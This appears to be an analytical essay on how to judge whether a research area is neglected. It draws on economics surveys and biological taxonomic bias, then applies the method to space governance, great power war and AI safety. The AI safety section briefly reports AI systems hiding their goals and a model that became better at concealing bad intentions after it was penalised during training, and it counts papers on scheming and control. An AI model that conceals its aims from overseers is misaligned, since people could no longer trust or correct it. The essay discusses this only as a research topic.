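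Each respondent answered one of two sets of questions. One set presented ten choices between research aims, such as policy relevance and basic research, and asked whether economics should shift towards either. On average, only 21 per cent were content with the current balance. The other set asked respondents to divide 100 points among 19 topics by how much economists should publish on each. The average answer gave finance 9.8 points less than its actual share of articles, and gave more to less popular subjects such as public economics and economic history. The total gap between the preferred and actual shares of topics had grown by about 7 points in the decade before the survey.

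Of the editorial board members at the top 50 journals, 65 per cent wanted more disruptive research, almost the same share as in the whole profession, so editors don't seem to be discouraging it. Andre and Falk suspect instead that economists misunderstand what their colleagues want. In a second survey, of 1,136 economists in 2022, most underestimated how many of their colleagues wanted change, and 80 per cent agreed that publishing in a high-level journal was of central importance when they chose a topic.

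| Change | Economists who want it | Average guess at that share | Economists who find the present kind of paper easier to publish well |
|---|---|---|---|
| More important questions, even with weaker evidence of cause and effect | 56% | 32% | 62% |
| More use of other disciplines | 79% | 41% | 59% |
| More disruptive research | 67% | 37% | 63% |

The explanation fits the figures, but there is no evidence here that correcting the misunderstanding would change what economists write. It is also easy to call for riskier research when other people will take most of the risks, and a general wish for research on more important questions doesn't show that any particular question is neglected. Still, the survey shows that a kind of work can be scarce in the journals even when most economists would welcome more of it, so scarcity alone is weak evidence that specialists think the work is pointless.

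Academics outside economics are also under pressure to choose publishable topics. In medical research, *Scientific rewards for biomedical specialization are large and persistent* reports that researchers who are one standard deviation more specialised get about 26 per cent more citations per paper. This reward is largest early in a career, when researchers most need a job, and shrinks with experience. *Tradition and Innovation in Scientists' Research Strategies* (2013) describes career pressure as a powerful incentive for caution, and recommends giving scientists job security that doesn't depend on early productivity.

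Caution could spread even if no scientists chose topics to advance their careers. O'Connor (2019), in *The Natural Selection of Conservative Science*, models research groups as a population in which successful groups reproduce by training students. A scientist with a successful cautious project can teach students to continue it. Success is harder to pass on when the project is risky, because the next risky project may fail. Over several generations in the model, cautious groups become dominant.

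### The animals that biologists study

Research in biology has a similar imbalance. Pollo and Kasumovic, in *Taxonomic bias*, used an algorithm to sort 1,383,803 papers in ecology and evolution by the animals they covered. Vertebrates appeared in 53.9 per cent of the papers that involved animals, although they make up 4.3 per cent of animal diversity. By these figures, an average vertebrate species gets about 22 times as many papers as an average invertebrate species. Biologists have discussed this bias since the early 2000s, but the overall share of papers on vertebrates has not fallen in 25 years.

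Counting species is a debatable way to decide how much research each group deserves, since a thousand similar beetle species may not need a thousand separate research programmes. Invertebrates also appear in more than half a million of the papers, so they are hardly neglected in absolute terms. The imbalance is more useful here for testing whether scientists avoid some animals because those animals are hard to study.

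In *Drivers of taxonomic bias in ecology and evolution*, Pollo and Kasumovic tested whether some animal groups are studied more because they are easier to study, by surveying 868 researchers who had collected data on behaviour. The researchers rated how easy it was to find, observe, rear or buy a species they had worked with. With some exceptions, the popular birds and mammals seemed no easier to study than other animals, and sometimes harder. Molluscs seemed easy to study both in the wild and in the laboratory, but only about 6 per cent of the researchers had ever worked with them.

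The researchers' choices matched their feelings more closely. People were more likely to have worked with a group if they were fond of it, though working with animals also seemed to increase fondness. Supervisors had usually suggested the species, except when the researcher already had a permanent job. Ease did matter for choices within a group, since researchers tended to find the most popular genera easiest to work with.

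One weakness of the ratings is that people rated animals they had chosen themselves, and those who studied molluscs may have picked the few convenient species. The 946 people who completed the survey were also only about 5 per cent of those who probably received an email invitation. Even so, the survey gives some reason to doubt that biologists pass over whole groups of animals because those animals are hard to study.

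### Telling a hard question from an unpopular one

An assessor can look for similar evidence about any gap. If specialists have found a question intractable, some of them should have tried to answer it. There may be papers explaining why the available methods fail, or senior researchers who remember where they got stuck. If the question is merely unpopular, specialists are more likely to say that it isn't really economics or biology, or that no good journal would publish an answer.

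Scientists often leave failed projects unpublished, so the assessor should talk to specialists as well as read. The assessor can ask them whether they would work on the problem if funding and a good publication were guaranteed. If a specialist says no and can name the obstacle, that is much better evidence that the problem is intractable than the small number of people working on it. The assessor can then check whether the obstacle remains, since a question that was hopeless in 1990 for lack of data may be easy now.

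Specialists can also mistake a convention for an obstacle. Animal Ethics' *Establishing a research field in natural sciences* (2020) describes how this happened in cognitive ethology, the study of animals' minds. Many scientists had long resisted the idea that those minds could be studied empirically. Marc Bekoff, one of the field's leading figures, remembers being told that people liked his data but couldn't publish "this kind of stuff", because he gave coyotes names and described their emotions. That objection was to his language and is little evidence about whether the question was tractable. Researchers on animal minds have since moved much closer to the cognitive ethologists' view, according to two philosophers who took part in the field's development.

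The work researchers produce after incentives change is even better evidence of why a gap existed. Once the British government started paying for research on farmed animal welfare, scientists produced plenty of it, so the earlier gap can't have been due mainly to intractability. If a funder supported a question generously for ten years and got only new descriptions of the problem, intractability would be the more likely explanation.

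Often the assessor will still be unsure, and should then put less weight on the headcount. Suppose two questions look equally promising to an outsider, but 10 people work on one and 100 on the other. Logarithmic returns make a newcomer worth ten times as much on the smaller one. The 100 may know something the outsider doesn't, though. Let the true promise of a question, meaning its importance times its tractability, grow with its headcount R as R^b. The exponent b measures how closely researchers' choices follow promise that the outsider can't see. A newcomer is then worth R^b ÷ R, with these results:

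- If b is 0, researchers' choices have nothing to do with the hidden promise, and the smaller question keeps its tenfold advantage.
- If b is 0.5, the advantage falls to about 3.
- If b is 1, researchers have already spread themselves so that a newcomer is worth the same on either question.

A low headcount is therefore most informative when it has a known cause unrelated to the area's promise, and knowing that cause is more useful than having a more precise count. Most people's indifference to wild animals is one such cause, and economists' mistaken beliefs about each other may be another.

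### When the neighbours help

The model with relevance weights treats the adjacent field purely as a substitute for direct work. That assumption fits a newcomer who wants to compare housing systems for hens. But someone who wants to know whether young turtles live good lives needs ecologists' records of how many hatchlings die and at what age. For this work the field is a complement, meaning that it makes the newcomer more productive.

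A simple formula for complements is

value = a^0.3 × d^0.5

where a is the number of people in the adjacent field and d the number of direct workers. The value of one more direct worker is the derivative with respect to d:

0.5 × a^0.3 ÷ d^0.5

Making the adjacent field ten times larger multiplies a newcomer's value by 10^0.3, or about 2. Making the direct workforce ten times larger divides it by 10^0.5, or about 3.2. A newcomer is therefore most valuable where a large field has produced plenty of useful material and few people are applying it to the problem. These exponents are invented, and if the first were 0.1 instead of 0.3, making the field ten times larger would raise the newcomer's value by only about a quarter.

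Most fields will be partly substitutes and partly complements. To represent this, let each member of the adjacent field also do 2 per cent as much direct work as a direct worker, so that

value = a^0.3 × (d + 0.02a)^0.5

The table gives the value of one more direct worker when there are already five. Each column is scaled so that the value is 1 when the adjacent field has 450 people. The substitute column uses the earlier model, with logarithmic returns and the same weight of 2 per cent.

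| People in the adjacent field | Substitute only | Complement only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 45 | 2.4 | 0.5 | 0.77 |
| 450 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4,500 | 0.15 | 2 | 0.77 |
| 45,000 | 0.015 | 4 | 0.50 |

When the adjacent field both supplies data and methods and takes the easy results, a newcomer's value rises and then falls as the field grows. It peaks when the field has 375 people, who together do as much direct work as 7.5 direct workers. Up to that size, the added data and methods outweigh the loss of easy results, but beyond it the loss is greater. The field grows a thousandfold across the table, while the newcomer's value changes by no more than a factor of about 2. With these numbers, an assessor could infer very little about the value of new work from the fact that a field is large.

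A large field nearby can make one new project more valuable and another less valuable. It is mostly a complement to a project that would use its data sets, adapt its methods and hire its graduates. It is mostly a substitute if a search keeps turning up papers that the newcomer had planned to write.

### Starting from almost nothing

Researchers in an area with no useful related fields have to produce their own data and methods and train their own people. saulius noticed this after finding three problems that almost nobody was working on: the treatment of baitfish, the release of farmed fish for anglers to catch, and the use of rodents as food for pet snakes. Someone taking up one of these problems would have to gather basic facts from scratch, start an organisation staffed entirely by beginners, and win support for a cause that most people had never heard of. The lack of competition had at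 first seemed to saulius to be an advantage.

By comparison, a donor who wants to expand a suicide hotline can pay an existing organisation. Its experienced staff can train new hires, and other donors already understand what the hotline is for.

Money doesn't always solve the problem. In its guide to careers in global priorities research, which it now marks as out of date, 80,000 Hours wrote that the field already had enough funding to hire more people who could show potential. But showing potential was hard because the field was new and had few mentors.

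Setup costs make the size of an investment matter. Suppose a new cause needs $200,000 for basic research and training before any further spending does good. A donor who divides $1 million equally among five such causes spends it all on setup, while one who puts it all into a single cause has $800,000 left for the work itself. In the comments on saulius's post, one reader therefore suggested measuring neglectedness for an investment of a stated size instead of for one extra dollar. Another warned that returns could stay close to zero until the total investment was extraordinarily large.

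saulius drew a modest conclusion: people should avoid launching too many causes with high setup costs, and should consider filling gaps within existing causes instead. The post calls this a minor argument, which the value of learning how promising a new cause is could outweigh. It contains no estimates of what setup costs actually are. For a research area beside a large university discipline they should usually be lower than for baitfish, since at least the methods and some trained people will be there.

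### Gaps inside crowded fields

Some effective altruists would rather stop scoring neglectedness and directly estimate what the next worker or dollar would achieve. They see the number of people in a field as only a clue to whether the best opportunities are already taken, and a poor clue if most of those people use ineffective methods. They think the ITN (importance, tractability, neglectedness) framework replaces one hard question with two. Their alternative is to examine the projects under way and ask whether someone could do better, which might reveal a very good opportunity even in a crowded field.

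New work can be valuable even when a large field surrounds it. The world spends more than $2 trillion a year on scientific research, so science as a whole is not neglected. Yet Open Philanthropy supported David Baker's laboratory at the University of Washington, and Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for computational protein design.

These facts are correct, but they don't show that the funder found a neglected area. Baker's team made its best-known breakthrough in 2003, when it designed Top7, a protein with a shape not seen in nature. Open Philanthropy's grant may well have been excellent, but it came more than a decade later, when Baker was already a leading scientist.

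Protein design is an example of a large field helping a small one. David Baker's software built new designs partly from fragments of known protein structures, which other biologists had spent decades working out. Counting structural biologists would have made protein design look crowded, but their results made the work possible.

A second example comes from American politics, where effective altruists say that polling and message-testing projects they started or funded have outperformed established organisations. The claim is plausible because people who join campaigns tend to have strong political beliefs, and may find it hard to separate what persuades voters from what they think. But campaigns keep many of their tests private, so outsiders can't easily check the claim.

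Even a direct estimate of a project's value has to account for who else is working on the problem. If several think tanks are about to run the same poll, paying for another achieves little, however important the subject. But a funder can often learn whether anyone else plans the same project by asking the few groups likely to do it, without counting everyone in political science.

Looking closely at the available projects takes too long to do for thousands of possible areas. A rough count is a reasonable way to make a shortlist, as long as people don't treat "not neglected" as a final verdict on everything in a large field. Once only a handful of areas remain, the closer look should usually replace the count.

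### Starting a field or redirecting one

Someone who finds a worthwhile gap can try to interest the existing field in it or build a new field around it. The charity Animal Ethics compared the histories of animal welfare science, conservation biology and cognitive ethology, using published accounts and interviews with eight experts.

Animal welfare science depended most on outsiders, and Animal Ethics doubts that the field would have appeared when it did without them. Conservation biology had more support among scientists from the start. Its founders held two large conferences in the late 1970s and early 1980s, then set up a society and a journal, with money from conservation organisations. Animal Ethics thinks this field would probably have emerged anyway, but with much less influence.

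Cognitive ethology received little outside money and remains small. Its founder, Donald Griffin, was a respected scientist who avoided moral questions because the study of animal minds was controversial enough already. Animal advocates therefore had little reason to see the research as relevant to their work, and didn't fund it.

Conferences, journals and training programmes each helped at least one of the three fields Animal Ethics studied, but they need a fair number of interested scientists to succeed. Until a field has that many, Animal Ethics recommends small grants, seminars and introductions between researchers who might work together. It admits that most of its lessons are common sense. It also studied only fields that survived, so we can't tell from the three histories how often such attempts fail.

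All three fields drew on older disciplines, so starting a field partly means getting people to change discipline. *The Costs of Early-career Disciplinary Pivots* (2026) finds that applicants who try to do this are already at a disadvantage in PhD admissions. A reference from someone who publishes in the new discipline seems to remove about three quarters of that disadvantage. Those who get in are less likely to graduate and no more likely to produce exceptionally influential work.

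Changing direction also seems to disadvantage established scientists. *Pivoting as an Adaptive Strategy to Geopolitical Tensions in U.S. Science* (2026) examines American scientists who had collaborated with Chinese colleagues and had trouble with funding as relations between the two countries worsened. Many changed topic, and those who did tended to have lower citation impact.

Degrees and citations measure how much changing topics harms a scientist's career, but they don't measure how much the move helps solve the problem. An economist might lose half their citations by moving to a neglected question and still do far more good there. But a funder who wants people to move will probably have to offer something in return, such as a secure job.

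Redirecting existing researchers is easiest when they can take up the question without leaving their discipline. An ecologist who already visits a seabird colony every week could record injuries as well as deaths, and publish the results in the usual journals. Starting a new field makes more sense when the question needs methods from several disciplines, and no journal or department in those disciplines will publish the answers or hire the people who work on it.

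The two approaches can also lead to different kinds of success. Researchers in psychology and other established fields adopted many ideas from Griffin's project and now study animal minds under other names. The project looks like a disappointment if judged by headcount, because few scientists call themselves cognitive ethologists.

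## How does the question come out for research on the long-term future?

Space lawyers, international relations scholars and machine learning researchers all study questions close to ones that could matter for people far in the future. Advocates of work on these long-term questions still call some of them neglected. The results of the tests of relevance vary from question to question, even within one area.

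### Rules for settling space

According to 80,000 Hours' *Space governance*, 400 to 500 people work directly on space governance, but fewer than five research it from a longtermist perspective, which gives great weight to effects on the very distant future. Together, those few may do the work of only one full-time researcher. The claim is that this longtermist research is neglected, so the 400 to 500 people count as the adjacent field, even though their work is also called space governance.

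According to a footnote, the larger number covers academic research, strategic planning in companies, and national and international agencies. The footnote gives no method, and the smaller number has no footnote. Both numbers may also be out of date, since the profile's author, Fin Moorhouse, lists the Future of Humanity Institute as a current employer, and it closed in 2024. "Fewer than five" may still be right, though, because interest in space among effective altruists seems to have declined after the collapse of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that had funded some of the work.

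The case for studying long-run rules today depends on early decisions lasting. If people settle space gradually, a founding document might shape the settlements, as the American constitution shaped a country whose population grew more than a hundredfold. If they send out fast probes that build copies of themselves, whoever designs the probes could fix the values of a great many settlements almost at once. Enforcing an agreement afterwards would be hard, because the nearest star is more than four light years away and a message and its reply would take over eight years. Supporters of this research therefore want an agreement before anyone leaves, when few governments or companies have much to lose from one.

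Space lawyers know a lot about which rules governments will accept. The Outer Space Treaty, in force since 1967, forbids countries to claim the Moon or a planet but leaves unclear whether a company may keep what it mines there. The Moon Agreement of 1979 called such resources the "common heritage of mankind", and no major spacefaring nation ratified it. Anyone drafting a rule for distant planets could apply that lesson directly.

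Much of the other work would be harder to use, because rules on mining, debris and satellite traffic assume that a government on Earth can punish a company that breaks them, which it couldn't do in a settlement several light years away. Space lawyers probably won't reach the long-run questions soon either, because governments and companies need advice about satellites and Moon bases first. But the field might be easy to redirect, since Moorhouse has the impression that many people in space law are unusually keen on new ideas.

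A relevance weight of about 0.01 seems reasonable for these long-run questions. At that weight, 450 people in space governance contribute as much as 4.5 people working directly on the questions, which roughly doubles the current five or fewer. Nobody has sampled the field's papers to check the weight, and it could easily be ten times too high or too low.

80,000 Hours suggests learning from the Antarctic Treaty, the law of the sea and the European colonisation of the Americas, and most people who study these won't be among the 400 to 500. If there were 5,000 of them, each with a weight of 0.001, they would add the equivalent of five direct workers.

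Long-run space governance is therefore almost certainly neglected, in the sense that it has few resources. Whether it deserves more is much less clear. Later and more powerful governments may ignore whatever people agree now. If the rules do last, better-informed people may wish that nobody had fixed them so early. Advanced AI could also arrive before large settlements and change the politics completely. These objections concern the area's importance and tractability, so pointing out that few people work on it does not answer them.

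For arms control and space debris, the 400 to 500 people should count almost in full. A country whose early-warning satellites stopped working might wrongly conclude that it was under attack, so agreements to protect satellites could help prevent a war. That is a good reason to work on space governance, but someone who relies on it can't count only the five longtermists when judging whether the field is neglected.

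Some effective altruists see space governance as a specialism rather than a separate cause. They think it helps, as international policy does, with other problems such as war, climate change and suffering in the far future. Asking whether it is neglected would then be like asking whether statistics is neglected. One critic, who works on funding for space research, adds that governments already know anti-satellite weapons are a terrible idea, and that the difficulty is enforcing a ban.

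The objection is convincing for satellites and debris. An assessor could score the problem of war instead, and count arms-control experts among the people working on it. The objection is weaker for space settlement, because the other causes don't include the question of who may own another solar system.

### War between great powers

80,000 Hours' *Great power conflict* does not call the whole problem neglected. It assumes that the American government employs about 250,000 people on issues broadly related to great power war, and that 5 per cent of their effort goes to the issues that matter most, which gives the equivalent of 12,500 people. It also assumes that 10,000 more people study international relations in think tanks and universities, and the same 5 per cent adds another 500. The total is 13,000, and including other countries could double or triple it. The estimate seems to date from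 2023.

The 5 per cent is a guess that works like a relevance weight. There is no separate count of direct workers, so any error in the weight changes the total by the same factor. If the right figure were 0.5 per cent, the total would be 1,300.

The total also combines research with government work, and officials make up 96 per cent of it. A diplomat who calms a border dispute makes war less likely without answering any research question. 80,000 Hours thinks putting policy into practice is more of a bottleneck than research, so the larger count suits its readers, who are choosing careers. A funder deciding whether to pay for another study should start from the smaller count of 500.

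Those 500 already ask the questions about the causes of war that a newcomer would ask. Scholars have counted about two great power wars a century over the past 500 years, and have tested whether the peace since 1945 shows that such wars have become rarer. At the old rate, there would have been about a 20 per cent chance of 80 years without one, so the peace is only modest evidence of a change. Scholars also still disagree about when deterrence works, and about whether trade and cultural contact make countries more peaceful. These questions are open, but so many people have studied them that probably few easy results remain.

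Much less research deals with how a war would affect the distant future. 80,000 Hours estimates a 0.05 to 2 per cent chance that a war will seriously damage humanity's long-term prospects this century, which is a 40-fold range. Most scholars of international relations have had no reason to narrow that range, so the long-term effects of war are probably neglected even though its causes are not. Historians who study how societies recover from wars could presumably contribute.

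80,000 Hours also guesses that reducing the chance of war by a given amount is at least ten times harder than doing the same for a more specific risk, such as a biological catastrophe. An assessor who uses this figure together with the count of 13,000 should check that the figure doesn't already reflect how crowded the field is, since crowding would then be counted twice. It mostly doesn't seem to, since the main reasons given for it are that experts disagree, that the effects of foreign policy are hard to predict, and that a policy such as nuclear deterrence may prevent large wars while making small ones more likely.

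### Experts in war and something else

80,000 Hours does call some approaches to great power war neglected. In particular, it wants more people who understand both international conflict and another serious risk, such as advanced AI or engineered diseases.

Few people have any particular combination of skills, so a small number is weak evidence of neglect. Suppose 10,000 scholars each work on two topics chosen at random from 30. There are 435 possible pairs of topics, so each pair has about 23 scholars on average. Almost any combination would look neglected by this measure, including many that nobody needs.

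The gap is more likely to be real if some decision requires both kinds of knowledge. For example, armed forces may want to use AI to process warnings of a nuclear attack faster. An engineer can estimate how often such a system would raise a false alarm, and a specialist in Russia or China can judge how leaders there would react to one. Whether to seek a treaty against these systems depends on both answers. Even then, it might be enough for the two specialists to work together, in which case a funder should pay for that instead of training people in both subjects.

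People also already work on the combination. 80,000 Hours itself lists several think tanks that work on AI and military risks, including the Center for Security and Emerging Technology and the Center for a New American Security. For biological risks, its list includes the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security. 80,000 Hours doesn't estimate how many staff at these organizations have the combined expertise.

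There is probably a real gap in expertise on war and AI, because important decisions seem to need it, but the evidence on the size of the gap is poor. The gap may also close quickly, since governments and AI companies have strong reasons to hire people with this expertise.

### AI safety

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025*, the best-known recent headcount, estimates that the field has about 1,100 full-time equivalents, up from 400 in 2022. About 600 of them do technical research, and the rest work on policy, advocacy and similar matters. The figures come from a search for organisations, done partly with an AI research tool, and an estimate of each one's staff, based mainly on its website.

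Commenters said the count was too high in some places and too low in others. A member of the Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which was listed with 25 staff, said perhaps a quarter of the centre's work was about governing very advanced AI. But an academic who works on technical safety said the count misses people whose employers don't describe themselves as AI safety organisations, and expected this to be the larger error.

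80,000 Hours' *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* agrees that the figure of 1,100 may be too low, and estimates that a few thousand people focus on the most important risks from advanced AI. It still calls these risks severely neglected compared with many other problems. For comparison, The Nature Conservancy, one environmental charity among many, has 3,000 to 4,000 employees.

Paper counts are more useful for comparing safety with machine learning as a whole. Silva (2026), in *Whose Safety?*, used language models to sort the titles and abstracts of papers from ten leading conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics. Safety papers rose from 34 in 2020, or 0.5 per cent of the total, to 1,282 of 20,160 in 2025, or 6.4 per cent. Their number more than doubled between 2024 and 2025, so even last year's headcounts may be well out of date.

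As with wild animal welfare, a small share can still be a lot of papers. The share matters here for a different reason. The problem grows if other researchers make AI more capable faster than safety researchers learn to control it.

The result also depends on what counts as safety. Silva includes research on aligning, interpreting or securing highly capable systems, but puts general work on reliability in a separate class. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, include reliability. They found 1,178 safety and reliability papers, or about 12 per cent, among 9,439 papers on generative AI from five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) also uses a wider definition than Silva's, and classes 2,874 papers as purely about safety. A significant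 portion of the papers reviewed for *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) concern safe reinforcement learning, which means getting a system to learn by trial and error without doing anything dangerous.

Even within Silva's narrower class, most papers are about a few topics. The table shows the three largest topics and four much smaller ones among 2,182 safety papers from 2020 to 2025.

| Main topic | What the researchers do | Papers |
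|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Work out what happens inside a model | 761 |
| Red-teaming | Attack a model to find its weaknesses | 422 |
| Alignment training | Train a model to behave as people want | 398 |
| Scheming and deception | Study whether models hide their aims | 14 |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could help cause a catastrophe | 11 |
| Control | Limit the harm from a model that works against its users | 2 |
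| Biorisk | Study how AI could add to biological dangers | 1 |

The last four topics relate most closely to the fear that people will lose control of AI or use it to cause a catastrophe, and they have 28 papers between them. That count surely understates the work on them, because Silva gives each paper only one main topic, and companies and institutes often publish on their own websites instead of at conferences. Strauss and colleagues had to collect Anthropic's papers from the company's website because the database they used contained none.

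### Work that companies would do anyway

Whether these catastrophic risks are neglected depends largely on how much other work on reliability, interpretability and training helps reduce them. AI companies have commercial reasons to fund all of that work.

One argument for counting this work is that companies need it to make usable products. In the comments on *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, the post's author quotes Ben Garfinkel's example of a robot that cleans houses. If its makers reward it only for removing dust, it might throw away dusty valuables or rip open a cushion to find more dust. Nobody would want the robot until its makers found a better way to give it goals, so the market pays for some alignment research. Another commenter, who was introducing AI into hospital radiology clinics, made a similar point about reliability and thought every major company deploying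 such systems was struggling with it.

*Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research* defends training from human feedback, in which people compare a model's answers and the model learns to give the kind they prefer. According to the essay, researchers who haven't tried basic solutions find it much harder to test their ideas about what will go wrong. If so, the commercial work partly complements research on deeper problems, because it gives researchers real systems and failures to study.

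The main argument against counting it is that companies fix the faults they can see. 80,000 Hours' *Risks from power-seeking AI systems* points out that an AI system good at hiding its goals could seem useful and harmless. Customers would return a robot that ripped up their cushions, but they would have no reason to return one that behaved perfectly until it no longer had to. Training can even make this problem worse. When OpenAI penalised a model for expressing bad intentions in its written reasoning, the model kept misbehaving and became better at hiding those intentions.

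Much of the work may also be less relevant than its name suggests. The commenter from radiology thought that over 90 per cent of research on explaining AI models did little to show how they work, because it was mainly meant to increase users' trust. That opinion is older and concerns a broader field than Silva's interpretability class, but an assessor would need to read some papers to know how much of it still holds.

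Some commercial research could also add to the danger. A model that follows instructions better will sell better, and the profits can pay for more powerful models. A relevance weight between 0 and 1 can't represent work that does harm, so an assessor would have to include this effect when estimating the size of the problem.

Safety may also require several things at once. If an AI system has to be both reliable and well-intentioned, a thousand papers on reliability won't make up for a lack of research on intentions, and counting all the papers together would hide that shortage.

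Someone worried about AI products already in use may see different gaps. Strauss and colleagues argue that business incentives push companies towards aligning and testing models before release. Only 4 per cent of the companies' papers, and 6 per cent of the universities', dealt with subjects such as persuasion, misinformation, or medical and financial uses. Much of the research on alignment would deserve little weight in judging whether these subjects are neglected.

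Estimates of the weight to give academic work have varied widely. In 2020, *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* estimated that 84,000 to 103,000 academics worked on AI, and treated the relevant part of their work as a fifth as effective as dedicated safety research. One commenter guessed that the dedicated groups did about 70 per cent of all the useful work, which would mean a much lower weight. Another was unsure whether research on a relevant topic would be 10 per cent or 98 per cent less useful if the researchers didn't have catastrophic risks in mind. The headcounts are out of date, but the disagreement about how much motives matter applies equally to today's commercial research.

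AI safety as a whole is clearly no longer the nearly empty field of the early headcounts. Someone who takes up interpretability or red-teaming will join hundreds of other researchers. Research on scheming and control is probably still neglected, though less than the conference papers suggest. Headcounts will also become a poorer measure of this work as AI systems do more of the research.

### Changing the weight tenfold

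The next table shows the effective amount of work on each question when the relevance weight is a tenth of the starting guess or ten times it. For the question about space, it assumes five direct workers. For AI safety as a whole, the adjacent work is the other 67,108 papers in Silva's collection. For scheming, control and the other two small topics, the adjacent work is the remaining 2,154 safety papers. The two starting weights for AI are illustrations, not measurements.

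| Question | Starting weight | At a tenth of that weight | At the starting weight | At ten times that weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-run rules for space | 0.01 | 5 people | 10 people | 50 people |
| Great power war, all work | 0.05 | 1,300 people | 13,000 people | 130,000 people |
| Great power war, research only | 0.05 | 50 people | 500 people | 5,000 people |
| AI safety as a whole | 0.01 | 2,200 papers | 2,900 papers | 8,900 papers |
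| Scheming, control and similar topics | 0.1 | 50 papers | 240 papers | 2,200 papers |

Long-run space governance still looks neglected at the highest weight. If returns are logarithmic, a newcomer would add only about a fifth as much as at the starting weight, but 50 people is still very few. Even if everyone in space governance counted fully, the total would be about 455, less than half the AI safety headcount of 1,100.

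Even at the lowest weight, the problem of great power war remains well staffed, since 1,300 people is still more than that headcount, and the 1,300 excludes every other country's officials. The conclusion about research is much less certain, because depending on the weight, the field could be as small as 50 researchers or as large as 5,000. A funder would therefore benefit from a better estimate of the weight.

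For AI safety as a whole, the weight given to related papers hardly affects whether the field looks neglected, because there are 2,182 safety papers even without the rest of machine learning. The weight matters much more for scheming and control. At the highest weight, every paper on interpretability or alignment training counts as much as a paper on deception, and scheming and control no longer look neglected. A random sample of the interpretability and alignment training papers would help show which weight is more realistic.

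There is no count of people with expertise in war and AI that could be adjusted. Someone could make a first count by going through the staff pages of the think tanks that 80,000 Hours lists.
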